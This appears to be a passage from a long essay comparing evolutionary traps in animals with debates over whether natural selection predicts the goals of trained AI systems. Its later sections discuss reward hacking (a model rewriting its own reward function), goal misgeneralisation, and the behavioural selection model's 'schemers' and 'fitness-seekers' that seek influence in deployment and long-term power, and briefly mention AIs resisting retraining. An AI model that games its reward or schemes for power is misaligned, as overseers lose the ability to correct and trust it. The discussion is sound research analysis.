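A supernormal stimulus can be harmless, but in an evolutionary trap the animal's old response now leads it to a harmful choice. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) set out the idea in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*. Animals make decisions using cues that were linked to good outcomes in the past. When people suddenly change the environment, a cue can lose that link while animals keep following it, so they survive or reproduce less well. Biologists use the term "ecological trap" when the decision is about where to live.

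In the worst cases, the most harmful option has the cues that once marked the best one, so animals prefer it (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019). A milder example is a Cuban tree frog photographed while trying to eat a Christmas light (National Geographic, 2013). Selection had given the frogs a tendency to attack glowing things, and Christmas lights are too recent for selection to have removed it.

These cases suggest a general rule for forecasting, which *Comparative cognition for conservationists* calls the cue similarity hypothesis. The more a new object resembles something that mattered in an animal's past, the more likely the animal is to respond to it in the same way. For example, turtles, seabirds and fish swallow plastic waste, which often has the colour, shape and motion of prey. The rule is useful only if we know which resemblances matter to that animal, and these are often not the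 ones a human would notice.

### Beetles and beer bottles

Male Australian jewel beetles (*Julodimorpha bakewelli*) try to mate with beer bottles. Robertson, Rehage and Sih review this case among many others in *Ecological Novelty and the Emergence of Evolutionary Traps* (2013). In a caption that ideonexus reproduces in *Bird Feeders, Pornography, and Other Evolutionary Traps*, they attribute the attraction to "supernormal strengths" of the colour and reflections that males associate with females.

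The male's rule seems to be roughly "approach things that look like this, and try to mate". *Semiochemical and Communication Ecology of the Emerald Ash Borer, Agrilus planipennis* describes similarly crude rules in other jewel beetles. Males land on dead beetles researchers have pinned to leaves and try to mate with them, so they need neither movement nor a live female's scent. Males of some species also land on other kinds of insect of about the right size and colour. Such mistakes presumably did little harm in the ancestral environment, because few things other than females looked like females, but a beer bottle is a new object that also fits the rule.

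Franklin, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, tested one of these cues in a different jewel beetle. They hung blue traps near flowering eucalyptus trees, half with a glossy varnish and half with a matt one. They estimate that in sunshine a glossy trap had a 51% chance of catching a male, compared with 14% for a matt trap. Under cloud, when gloss is hard to see, glossy traps had no advantage. The totals for sunny periods were closer, at 62 beetles in the glossy traps and 54 in the matt ones, which suggests that the matt traps that did catch beetles caught several each.

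They also stuck painted resin beetles to the trees. Glossy models attracted about 1.3 beetles in ten minutes and matt ones 0.6. But once a male had arrived, gloss made no detectable difference to whether he tried to mate. Males may use gloss to find possible mates from a distance and colour to judge them up close.

Franklin and colleagues think gloss "probably" explains why *Julodimorpha* males approach beer bottles too, but this is an explanation after the fact, by analogy with another species. A biologist who had done these experiments on *Julodimorpha* before anyone threw a bottle into the bush could reasonably have predicted that males would approach large, shiny objects of the right colour, but not that the objects would be beer bottles.

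The right combination of cues also seems to differ between related species. *Enhancing Buprestidae monitoring in Europe* found that adding decoy beetles to traps didn't increase catches of European jewel beetles, although decoys had worked elsewhere. In earlier research, one species responded strongly to decoys on blue sticky traps but not on yellow ones.

### False water

Mayflies, dragonflies and many other insects lay their eggs in or near water, and many of them find the water by the polarisation of light reflected from it. Light has an electric field that oscillates at right angles to the beam. In direct sunlight the field oscillates in every such direction, but in light reflected off a flat pond it oscillates mostly horizontally. Many insects can see this horizontal polarisation, though humans barely can.

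More than 300 species of aquatic insect fly towards horizontally polarised light when searching for water, according to Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*. Natural water polarises 30% to 70% of the light it reflects. Man-made surfaces such as glass, asphalt and car paint commonly polarise 80% to 99%, so to some insects they are a supernormal version of a pond. Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context*, found that lamplight reflecting off asphalt also makes roads look like ponds at night.

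According to Blaho, Herczeg and colleagues (2014), in *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces*, these insects take a surface for water if more than 15% of the light it reflects is polarised and the direction of polarisation is within 10 degrees of horizontal. The roof and bonnet of a dark car meet both conditions. Mayflies lay batches of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs on them, and the eggs dry out and die.

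An observer who knew that mayflies recognise water by the polarised light it reflects would expect them to land on dry cars, solar panels and shop windows, whereas someone who knew only that they need water would expect them to ignore a dry car. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports a test using solar panel covers that copy the microscopic texture of rose petals, which reduces the polarised reflection. Horseflies and a species of mayfly almost stopped landing on them. This is much better evidence for the cue than a photograph of mayflies on a windscreen, because the researchers changed the surface and the insects responded as the rule implied.

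### Forecasts made before the test

Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005), in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps*, recommended using the idea of evolutionary traps to predict the harm that invasive species do. But the research available to support such predictions is limited. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* notes that researchers have put more effort into documenting ecological traps than into understanding the senses behind them. Robertson, in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence*, warns that much of the literature cited in support of such traps "may be weak at best". *Rapid environmental change in games* adds that few people have built explicit mathematical models of how animals first respond to rapid change.

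The best forecast among these studies concerns tsetse flies, which spread sleeping sickness in Africa. People control them with insecticide-treated cloth, so it helps to know which colours attract them. Flies have five types of light-sensitive cell across most of the eye. *Developing photoreceptor-based models of visual attraction in riverine tsetse* took field data on cloth panels of many colours, calculated how strongly each fabric would stimulate each type of cell, and related the results to the number of flies each fabric had attracted. The resulting models can score any fabric whose reflected light can be measured or calculated, including fabrics that don't exist yet.

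In *Optimising targets for tsetse control*, Santer, Vale and colleagues (2019) used models of this kind to choose a violet dye. They predicted that violet polyester would attract more flies than a typical blue polyester with the same weave, and possibly more than the standard black cotton. They then tested all three in Zimbabwe. Violet caught 1.5 to 1.6 times as many females as black. It also caught more females than blue in three of four comparisons, with no significant difference in the fourth. Results for males were less consistent.

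The same models failed on a comparison that looked easier. They implied that black cotton would catch more than the typical blue polyester, but in most comparisons the two caught about the same number, and in one the blue caught significantly more. Santer and colleagues suggest that the black cotton had faded during the trial, or that the models need refining for particular species and conditions.

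In their work on cars, Blaho and colleagues laid shiny black, matt black and matt grey panels on the ground and counted the insects each attracted. Matt grey attracted roughly 11 to 16 times as many mayflies as either black panel, although it polarised light the least. Matt black attracted about as many as shiny black. This was a bigger surprise, because rough surfaces scatter light and usually reduce its polarisation, so one would expect matt paint to attract fewer insects than shiny paint. Horseflies and long-legged flies behaved more as expected and went least to the matt grey.

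Blaho and colleagues afterwards proposed that matt grey attracted the most mayflies because these mayflies prefer calm water, which reflects light of fairly even polarisation, and the matt grey panel was the most even of the three. That may be right, but it has the same weakness as the explanations of ice cream. If matt grey had attracted the fewest mayflies, its weak polarisation could have explained that just as easily.

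Researchers wrongly predicted how barn swallows would respond to the begging calls of cuckoo chicks. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and earlier research had suggested that exaggerated begging calls make foster parents bring more food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested this by playing recordings of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. The researchers expected the swallows to feed their young more often. Instead, fathers fed them less, and mothers did too when the recorded chick had been raised by one of the cuckoo's usual hosts.

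Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues predicted that dragonflies and damselflies living near many cars would have become less attracted to artificial polarising surfaces. They tested this at four places in Mexico, where car counts ranged from 0 to 257. To separate the cues, they set out trays with and without water, some strongly polarising and some not. They found few significant differences between places. Some species preferred the polarising trays, while others responded more to water or colour.

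These studies are too few and too varied to give a success rate, but the predictions that failed were mostly more detailed than the ones that succeeded. Blaho and colleagues correctly predicted that mayflies would treat car paint as water, but were wrong about which paint would attract the most of them. The cuckoo study is an exception, because the expected response did not appear at all.

### Senses and selection history

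A forecaster can learn from selection history what a response was for. Tsetse flies need blood, mayflies need water, and male beetles need females. To predict what these animals will do around new objects, the forecaster also needs to know which cue the animal uses to find what it needs, how strong the cue must be, whether more of it is always better, and what else the animal checks. In the cases above, researchers mostly learned this by studying the animals themselves. They built the tsetse models from studies of the flies' eyes and from earlier catches, and knowledge of what tsetse ancestors fed on contributed very little.

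Biology therefore gives some support to both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that knowing what a process selected for leaves much about the resulting creature unknown, but their critics are right that careful study of the creature can reveal much of the rest, at least about the class of things it will pursue. *Exploiting common senses*, a review of sensory methods in conservation, lists many cases in which people have used such knowledge, for example to reduce the number of animals caught accidentally in fishing gear. Conservationists can often do this without ranking every surface or sound correctly.

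None of these animal examples reaches the most demanding level of detail. A mayfly chooses among the surfaces people leave around, and can't make a better false pond. The tsetse researchers came closest, because they searched through possible dyes for ones the flies would prefer, much as an agent with many options would search for what it prefers. But they searched only among colours of cloth, using models fitted to other colours of cloth. We can't use those models to predict what a tsetse fly would find most attractive among all possible objects, including ones with shapes, smells or movements that nobody has tried.

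## The case that evolution is the wrong model for AI training

Both sides of the dispute over ice cream assume that natural selection is a reasonable model for AI training. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks it is a very bad one. He argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that anyone who understood natural selection could easily have predicted that humans would not pursue genetic fitness. He says the reasons for this don't apply to AI. The essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The prize prompted critical replies from Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI.

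### What each process adjusts

Natural selection changes genes, and genes don't contain an adult's knowledge or opinions. They build a brain that can learn, and they influence which experiences it finds rewarding. This is two-level optimisation, in which an outer process shapes a learner that then learns on its own. In ordinary AI training, gradient descent works directly on the network that will later act. Pope matches up the parts as follows.

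| What it does | In a human | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Parameters |
| Applies it to the present situation | Current brain activity | Current activity in the network |

Selection acts on the first row and gradient descent on the second. Pope accepts that genes directly wire some circuits, such as those that regulate the heartbeat and probably those behind the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. But he thinks people learn most of what they know and value during their lives.

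On this account, people don't value genetic fitness because our ancestors had no concept of it. Nobody can value something without a concept of it, so selection could not favour reward circuitry that made people care about fitness. It could only favour circuitry that made them value things they could learn about at the time. It would be an enormous coincidence if the same circuitry also made people care about fitness once biologists had explained it. Pope compares this to steering a plane to a particular airport by shaping its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have a concept of human values while gradient descent is still changing its weights.

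*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a later critique, reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of genes. It argues that no genome could ensure that every adult who grows from it, in any environment, cares only about one highly abstract goal. Some possible brains do have such goals, so selection's failure to produce them may only show that goals are hard to specify through genes. The AI equivalent would be to choose only a network's architecture and learning settings and hope it came to share its developers' aims, which no developer is trying to do.

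This is a good explanation of why fitness itself is missing from human motives. It is less reassuring about AI, because direct access to a network's parameters does not give direct access to its goals. Two goals that lead to the same outputs in training get the same score. Having a concept of human values also makes it possible for an AI to adopt them, but does not ensure that it will. To predict human writing, a language model has to represent the values of many kinds of people, including values that no developer would want it to have.

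### A billion brain updates per generation

Pope also uses the two levels to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. Soares had treated that growth as a warning that AI might go through a "sharp left turn" of its own.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, which Pope considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes a single step. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a person learns is passed on, Pope calculates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The estimate treats one brain update as worth at least as much as one generation of selection, and Pope thinks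 it is probably worth more.

He infers that human abilities took off because culture began to preserve some of what each generation learned. For a very long time before that, each generation did billions of steps of learning and the results were lost. AI developers don't waste computation on this scale, since they put most of it into one large training run. To repeat the human pattern, they would have to build an inner learner whose own objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Researchers have tried milder two-level methods. One used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of that computation.

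Pope illustrates the point with an imaginary car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because its managers, who are insane space clowns, use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can therefore learn almost nothing from its record. Mowshowitz replied that if such a company had come to dominate the car market, we would learn a good deal about whether companies notice obvious dangers. Pope answered that evolution isn't an organisation that makes decisions, so its failures aren't evidence about how organisations fail.

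Mowshowitz also thought that Pope's three conditions were too strict. In his view, an inner learner could cause trouble even if nobody built it on purpose, and it might not need billions of times more optimisation. Pope replied that he had listed what it would take to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, not every way training could go wrong. This is a fair defence, but it means his argument does not rule out failures that arise in other ways.

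Kulveit disputes the history itself. Animals have many ways to pass on what they have acquired, including teaching, imitation, symbiotic microbes and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons are "mirror neurons", which fire both when the monkey does something and when it watches another do the same. Kulveit finds it odd that, if passing on learning offered such a large benefit, animals equipped to do it gained so little from it.

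Kulveit suggests other explanations. For example, culture may have become a second evolutionary process, running on many brains at once and finding advantages such as fire, symbolic language and specialised trades. Pope's conclusion depends on our understanding the mechanism, and Kulveit thinks we don't. One commenter replied that Kulveit's examples of imitation are much weaker than speech, because imitation copies how to do something without explaining why it works.

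Kulveit's objection matters more for the sudden growth in abilities than for goals, because whatever started human culture, genes still had to act through a brain that learns. But he agrees with Pope that people should be sceptical of strong conclusions about AI drawn from human evolution, including those about sudden jumps.

### How much the human example can tell us

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope put the dispute in terms of probability. He was discussing the sudden growth in abilities, but the same reasoning applies to human goals. Let *G* be the hypothesis that trained systems generally tend to depart from what their training scored, and let *H* be the fact that humans departed from fitness. Bayes' rule gives the odds on *G* after we take *H* into account:

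P(*G* | *H*) / P(not *G* | *H*) = [P(*G*) / P(not *G*)] × [P(*H* | *G*) / P(*H* | not *G*)]

How strongly the human example supports *G* depends on the last ratio. If humans would probably have pursued fitness without a general tendency to depart from it, the ratio is large and the support is strong. Pope thinks the two-level structure made the departure almost certain whether or not *G* is true, which would put the ratio close to 1 and hardly change the odds. Even a learner that did exactly what its rewards taught it would behave very differently in a modern city than on the savannah.

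Mowshowitz asks us to imagine a world where civilisation grew gradually over millions of years and humans consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. People in that world would surely be more optimistic about AI, so the actual world should make us at least a little more pessimistic. Pope replies that such a world is close to impossible, and that its existence would overturn nearly all his views about how optimising processes gain abilities.

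They could both be right. If an outcome was almost certain beforehand, we learn very little from seeing it, although we would have learned a lot from its absence. Suppose someone thinks *G* is 50% likely and would make the human departure certain. If the departure was 90% likely even without *G*, the human example raises their confidence in *G* only to about 53%. If it was 20% likely without *G*, their confidence rises to 83%. Calling the human example "no evidence" is therefore too strong unless we are completely sure of Pope's mechanism, but someone who is fairly sure of it should still treat the example as weak evidence.

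### Separate training runs

The argument from evolution treats humanity as a single network that was trained in the ancestral environment and then went through a distribution shift into the modern world. Pope objects that people learn throughout their lives, so an ancestral hunter and a modern office worker are two different learners with similar genes but different training experiences.

The taste for ice cream then looks much less mysterious. Modern people eat it, find it rewarding and come to want more, much as their ancestors did with gazelle meat. Pope adds that two systems trained on different data usually differ more from each other than a single system's behavior differs between two situations. If we treat human history as a single training run, we will therefore expect AI systems to be less stable than they are.

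Mowshowitz accepts that this would explain the difference between ancestral and modern humans, but he doesn't find it comforting. If the outcome depends so heavily on the training data and conditions, each new AI, trained on new data with new techniques, could turn out differently. Pope was baffled by this objection, because he couldn't see where else a system's goals would come from. The two views are compatible. Developers can influence the result by choosing the data and conditions, but they also keep changing them, often without knowing how the changes will affect the system's goals.

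Pope's distinction also becomes less clear if an AI keeps learning after its developers release it. Such a system would be much like a person who grows up without ice cream and then discovers it. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, expected future language models to become able to learn on their own.

Contraception fits Pope's account less well than ice cream does. The first women to take the contraceptive pill had grown up without it, so they had already learned what they wanted before they met the new option. Many presumably took it because they already wanted fewer children, or wanted them later, so Pope could reply that the change was fairly mild. But the change in births was large, and births are the measure closest to what selection favoured.

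### How much a genome can specify

A genome also holds far less information than a brain, and none of what the individual learns in its lifetime. Barnett and colleagues argue that selection therefore has only coarse control over an organism's motives. They compare selection to training a meta-algorithm, a program that itself trains a neural network. The network's quirks may well be hard to predict from the meta-algorithm's objective, but that is little evidence of how well we could predict the network if we trained it directly and knew both its objective and its data.

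They think gradient descent is more like the learning that happens inside a brain than evolution. For example, if a child grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral, we can reliably predict that the child will come to consider it immoral too, which is what the upbringing was meant to achieve.

The example is plausible, but it only tests the child on a question that the upbringing covered, whereas goal misgeneralisation concerns questions that training didn't cover. Suppose that, as an adult, the same person hears about a deal in which someone sells a field for cash and agrees to buy it back next year at a higher price. This works much like a loan with interest, though nobody calls it one. The person might accept the deal if they had learned a rule against charging interest, but object to it if they had learned to care about people in debt. In either case, they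 would have condemned lending at interest with equal conviction before then.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite lesson from the size of the genome, which they think pushed selection towards simpler solutions than gradient descent needs to find. Pope sees no particular reason why selection would find simpler solutions than gradient descent if both were training the same network, and he notes that gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simplicity. He also thinks the comparison is probably invalid, because selection adjusts a learning process whereas gradient descent adjusts the network that has learned.

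The number of adjustable parameters doesn't by itself show whether evolution is a good model for AI training. Having billions of them gives developers finer influence over behaviour, but it also means that more combinations of parameter values fit the same training data. How predictable the result is therefore depends on which combinations the learning method favours (its inductive bias).

### Whether humans kept their goals

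The critics discussed so far accept that humans abandoned what selection optimised for, but deny that AI systems will do the same. Kaj Sotala questions whether humans abandoned it. He thinks selection favoured a large and changing set of traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favoured each one.

He illustrates this with someone who breeds moths for a light colour. The breeder starts with 100 moths that carry light and dark versions of a gene. All the light moths get to breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene, the light version leaves 45 copies in the next generation for every copy in this one, and the dark version leaves 32.5. Those figures are the two versions' fitnesses, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness rather than for light colour.

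In nature, selection can also reverse direction. Soot from factories gave dark peppered moths better camouflage in England, and when the air became cleaner, light moths took over again. Some bacteria benefit from making a toxin and its antidote while most rivals have no defence. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and later so does making the antidote, until the cycle can begin again. By contrast, developers who train an AI to classify pictures keep the same criterion throughout. Sotala therefore expects AI systems to be more likely than animals to do what they were selected for.

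Leo Gao replied that the moths' colour changes share an explanation. A colour becomes common when it helps moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe what nature selects for better than any particular colour does. A breeder, by contrast, picks a colour first and then arranges for moths of that colour to survive. Gao also pointed out that AI training can have changing targets. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against other programs might win early on with a tactic that stops working once its opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that this program is rewarded for winning throughout its training, whereas the bacteria are more like a program rewarded first for winning and then for losing. Gao readily conceded parts of this, because his argument doesn't depend on training having a single fixed goal.

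They disagree more seriously about what modern behaviour shows. Yudkowsky's account implies that the link between human desires and reproduction broke when technologies such as contraception arrived. Sotala replies that a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because infants die if nobody looks after them. People also had to want children and want to care for them, and most people still do. In one 2022 study, 22% of those polled neither had children nor wanted any.

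Limiting the number of children is not new either. Sotala cites anthropological research on foraging societies in South America. The Aché of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and during one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to have small families because they have to carry their young from place to place, while farmers tend to have larger ones because they can put children to work. On this view, people have always weighed children against other things they want, and modern conditions have only changed the balance. Sotala thinks training an AI to care about human values would be like selecting humans to care about their offspring, and humans still care about their offspring today.

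Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, thinks infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. He also asks why so few men donate sperm. Some donors have had hundreds of children with little effort, so he estimates that a typical man who doesn't donate gives up an increase of more than 10,000% in his fitness. Men can learn this by reading and reasoning, without a new instinct, but almost none of them act on it. Gwern would not want a powerful AI to serve human values as badly as humans have served genetic fitness.

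Sotala answered that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to one, and that this is enough to explain why men don't. Both are right about the facts, but they judge human behaviour by different standards. Men fall short of the highest possible fitness by a factor of a hundred or more, though their behaviour has departed very little from the drives that selection gave them.

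Which standard suits AI depends on what developers can reward. If they can directly reward what they care about, a system that keeps its trained drives will probably serve them well, as Sotala expects. But if they can only reward something that usually accompanies it, such as a human rater's approval, the system could keep its trained drive and still fail them by Gwern's standard. Gao's point about abstract drives adds another difficulty, because a drive such as curiosity can lead to completely new behaviour without changing.

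*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also questions the standard of fitness. Selection favours inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal could easily make several extra copies of its DNA in every cell, but this would not make it any fitter. Most people want there to be future people much like themselves, so by this measure they partly want what selection favours. This weakens the DNA replacement treatment that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. If the new molecular machinery passed on the parents' traits, much of what selection favours would survive the loss of the DNA. The sperm bank example doesn't have this weakness, because a donor's children inherit his traits.

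### A designer in place of evolution

Some people have tried to rebuild the argument without comparing gradient descent to natural selection. In one version, posted in an online discussion, an imaginary designer called Ev creates humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns during its lifetime and adds drives. Injuries cause pain, so people avoid them. Sweet food is rewarding, especially to the hungry, and people like to explore their surroundings. Ev tests her design on the savannah, adjusts it until it works, then leaves it to run.

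After 100,000 years, some of Ev's humans avoid walking under ladders or care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Some dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. Others satisfy their urge to explore in video games, without leaving the house. The commenter thinks Ev would have struggled to anticipate these outcomes in any detail, even though she designed every drive and the whole learning method.

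Here Ev corresponds to the programmers, a human lifetime to AI training, and adult humans to finished AI systems. Both sides of the comparison now include learning within a lifetime, so Pope's two-level objection no longer applies in its original form. The commenter assumes that future developers will give AI systems something like built-in drives, and that some of those systems will act on their own and invent new technology.

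Pope has said that people often try to rescue the analogy by putting programmers in evolution's place, and that this also fails because the causes that lead programmers to choose a training method are very different from those that produced the human brain. This objection has limited force against the story of Ev, which begins after she has made her choices and covers only their consequences.

Two other differences matter more. Ev leaves her humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can inspect a system, retrain it or withdraw it, at least as long as it can't resist. Developers can also train a language model on countless examples of the behaviour they want, while Ev has to work entirely through built-in drives. The commenter concedes that, with hindsight, we might say Ev should have foreseen some of this. Someone who knew that humans liked sweet things could have guessed that they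 would invent sweeter ones, but could hardly have guessed that they would worry about ladders.

Another participant in the same discussion thought that anyone who wants an analogy should use the brain. Brain research has inspired several advances in AI, including the convolutional networks that recognise images, but the participant knew of none inspired by evolution. Defenders of the evolution analogy listed parallels. For example, bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics lose out to ordinary bacteria when there are no antibiotics, and networks trained to withstand attacks generally perform worse overall. The participant replied that such parallels are easy to find once the results are known, and that a useful analogy would have predicted something new.

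The brain may be a better model, but it doesn't support the idea that systems want whatever their training scored. Pope himself points out that human brains learn to predict what they will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make their view more predictable, though he allows that some may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. He likewise thinks language models predict text because training made them good at it, not because they want to. He thinks training on an objective almost never produces a system that aims to maximise it. He agrees with Yudkowsky on this point, but is far more optimistic about what training produces instead.

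### The claim without the analogy

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the argument from evolution to a forecast about war. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, so fewer than a million is a reasonable first guess for the next war. It would be absurd to estimate the casualties of a war already under way in the same way, because direct evidence about that war counts for much more. A loose analogy with evolution may have been a sensible part of a best guess about AI in 2005, when nobody had systems like today's, but researchers can now train AI systems and observe how they behave in new situations.

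The critique accepts the weak conclusion that if a process picks out things that meet some criterion, and those things have goals, their goals need not be to meet that criterion as well as possible. Humans show that this can happen, but not how often it happens or how much harm it does.

One commenter on the critique argued that the important claim doesn't depend on evolution. The claim is that when training adjusts a very large number of parameters until a system makes few errors, we can't tell from the low error rate how the system achieves it. We therefore can't infer much about its behaviour outside training unless we study it further. The commenter saw evolution as one piece of evidence for this claim, perhaps the main one.

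An example from algebra supports this. Suppose that in the training data, the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the outputs 0, 1 and 2. The formula *y* = *x* fits perfectly, and so does *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), because the added part is zero at all three points. At *x* = 3, the first formula gives 3 and the second gives 9. Infinitely many other formulas also fit, and their values at *x* = 3 can be any number.

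So the general claim holds without support from biology, but it is only the weak reading of the argument from evolution. On this reading, the training score doesn't determine later behaviour, though something else might. Pope thinks that the learning method and the data together determine a great deal. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by varying only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million parameters. He also cites research in which parts of separately trained networks still worked when joined together. He takes both as signs that similar training produces similar networks.

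That would not make the networks safe, since they could all share the same unintended goal. But developers who found the goal in one network could expect it in the next, which would make the form of a failure easier to foresee. Similarly, in the algebra example, someone who knew that the fitting method always chose the simplest formula would correctly predict 3, but they would have to learn this rule from the method, because the three data points don't contain it.

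## Forecasting an AI's goals from what its training reinforces

If evolution is a poor guide to an AI's goals, a forecaster needs other evidence. One proposal is to look at selection in the AI's own training. The forecaster finds out which behaviours training strengthened, then asks what motives could have produced them. Pope outlined a version of this in a comment on Sotala's essay about natural selection. He would look at how training changed the system's behaviour, and he thinks it is a mistake to judge a training process by comparing its "true" objective with the goal of the system it produces.

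### Reward as the size of an update

People often describe reward as the thing a reinforcement learning agent is trying to get. Pope says that reward only measures how strongly training updates the agent's behaviour. He points to the update rule of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. For each action the agent took, the algorithm changes the network's parameters like this:

θ ← θ + α · *G* · ∇ ln π(*a* | *x*)

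Here θ is the parameters, *x* is the situation the agent was in, and *a* is the action it took. π(*a* | *x*) is the probability the network gave that action in that situation. Moving the parameters a small step along the gradient, ∇ ln π(*a* | *x*), makes the action more likely. *G* is the return, the total reward the agent collected from that point on, often with later rewards counting for less. The learning rate α is a small number that the developers choose.

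Suppose a simulated mouse reaches a junction, and its network has a single parameter θ. The mouse turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so at θ = 0 it is equally likely to go either way. Here the gradient for a right turn is 1 minus the probability of turning right, which is 0.5 at θ = 0. The mouse turns right, finds cheese and gets a return of 1. With α = 0.4, the new value of θ is 0 + 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of a right turn next time is 55%. A return of 2 would have raised it to 60%, and a return of 0 would have left it at 50%. If the mouse had turned left and got the same return of 1, left turns would have become 55% likely.

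A positive return makes the action taken more likely, and a negative return makes it less likely. The size of the return sets the size of the change. The calculation doesn't include a reason for turning right. In a network with millions of parameters, the same kind of step after a positive return slightly strengthens whatever processing led to the turn, which might be a response to cheese or a habit of heading for one corner.

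Pope cites an experiment in which researchers trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the corner. This was a failure if the goal was to reach the cheese, but it was exactly what training had reinforced. Pope concludes that forecasts should start from the actions a system took in training, because those actions contain most of the information that shaped the network.

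He also cites research on offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of earlier behaviour. On many standard datasets, these systems performed well and safely even when the researchers replaced all the rewards with zeros or reversed their signs. This result applies only partly to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent produces its own record and earlier rewards affect what it tries next.

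Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had argued along the same lines in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, if an agent gets a reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the parts of it that recognise and look for rubbish. The agent may then come to care about rubbish without caring about reward.

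Pope's approach narrows the range of plausible forecasts, but it often leaves several. Before anyone moved the cheese, every path the mouse had taken fitted both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner". Someone who had studied those paths could have named the two candidates, but would have needed more evidence to choose between them. One reader of Pope's comment couldn't see how this way of thinking could make a false prediction.

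### Agents that can plan for reward

Gwern thinks that arguments of this kind, including Turner's, overstate the importance of a minor fact about simple algorithms. REINFORCE is "model-free", meaning it adjusts behaviour by trial and error without predicting what an action will lead to. A model-based agent does predict this, so it can choose an action that has never earned it reward. Gwern again uses the example of sperm banks. Men can work out how donating would affect their fitness without ever having been rewarded for it. Few care enough to act on this, but an agent that wanted reward and could plan in the same way would look for new ways to get it, and its past actions might be a poor guide to the ones it found.

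Gwern adds that the training algorithm alone doesn't tell us whether an agent will pursue reward, because a model-free algorithm can produce a network that has learned to plan internally. Pope's formula still describes how training changes such a network. If planning for reward led to high returns, training would strengthen that planning too. The formula therefore shows only that an agent won't necessarily pursue reward.

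Turner has since moved closer to his critics. He once argued that an agent would settle on its main goals early in reinforcement learning, before it had any concept of reward. He now accepts that this doesn't fit language models, which have read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning begins. But he still expects that ordinary training will not produce what he calls a reward optimizer, a system that reliably chooses reward when it can't both get reward and finish the task. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could rewrite its own reward function but did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

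### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, allow for both simple habits and planning in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Mallen later restated and corrected parts of it in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model's basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", any piece of processing in an AI that can drive its actions. Mallen and Shlegeris ask which patterns will still drive the AI's behaviour after developers deploy it.

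They answer by tracing consequences. A pattern leads the AI to act in a certain way during training. The action changes something in the world, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. That affects the reward, the reward affects how much training strengthens the pattern, and the developers then decide whether to deploy the resulting AI. A pattern that gets through all of this has influence in deployment, and it could use that influence to get other things. In its simplest form, the chain is:

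action → good result on the task → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

The patterns most likely to survive are those whose actions in training do the most to give them influence in deployment. Mallen describes three classes of motive that would do this well. They differ in which part of the chain from actions to influence the AI cares about for its own sake.

A *fitness-seeker* is an AI whose goal is influence in deployment or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. A *schemer* has a goal that comes after influence, which could be almost any long-term goal, and it seeks influence to gain the power to pursue that goal. A *kludge* is a collection of drives aimed at things near the start of the chain, such as flattering the user or hard-coding the expected answers to tests. Human appetites, such as hunger and the liking for sweetness, are most like a kludge.

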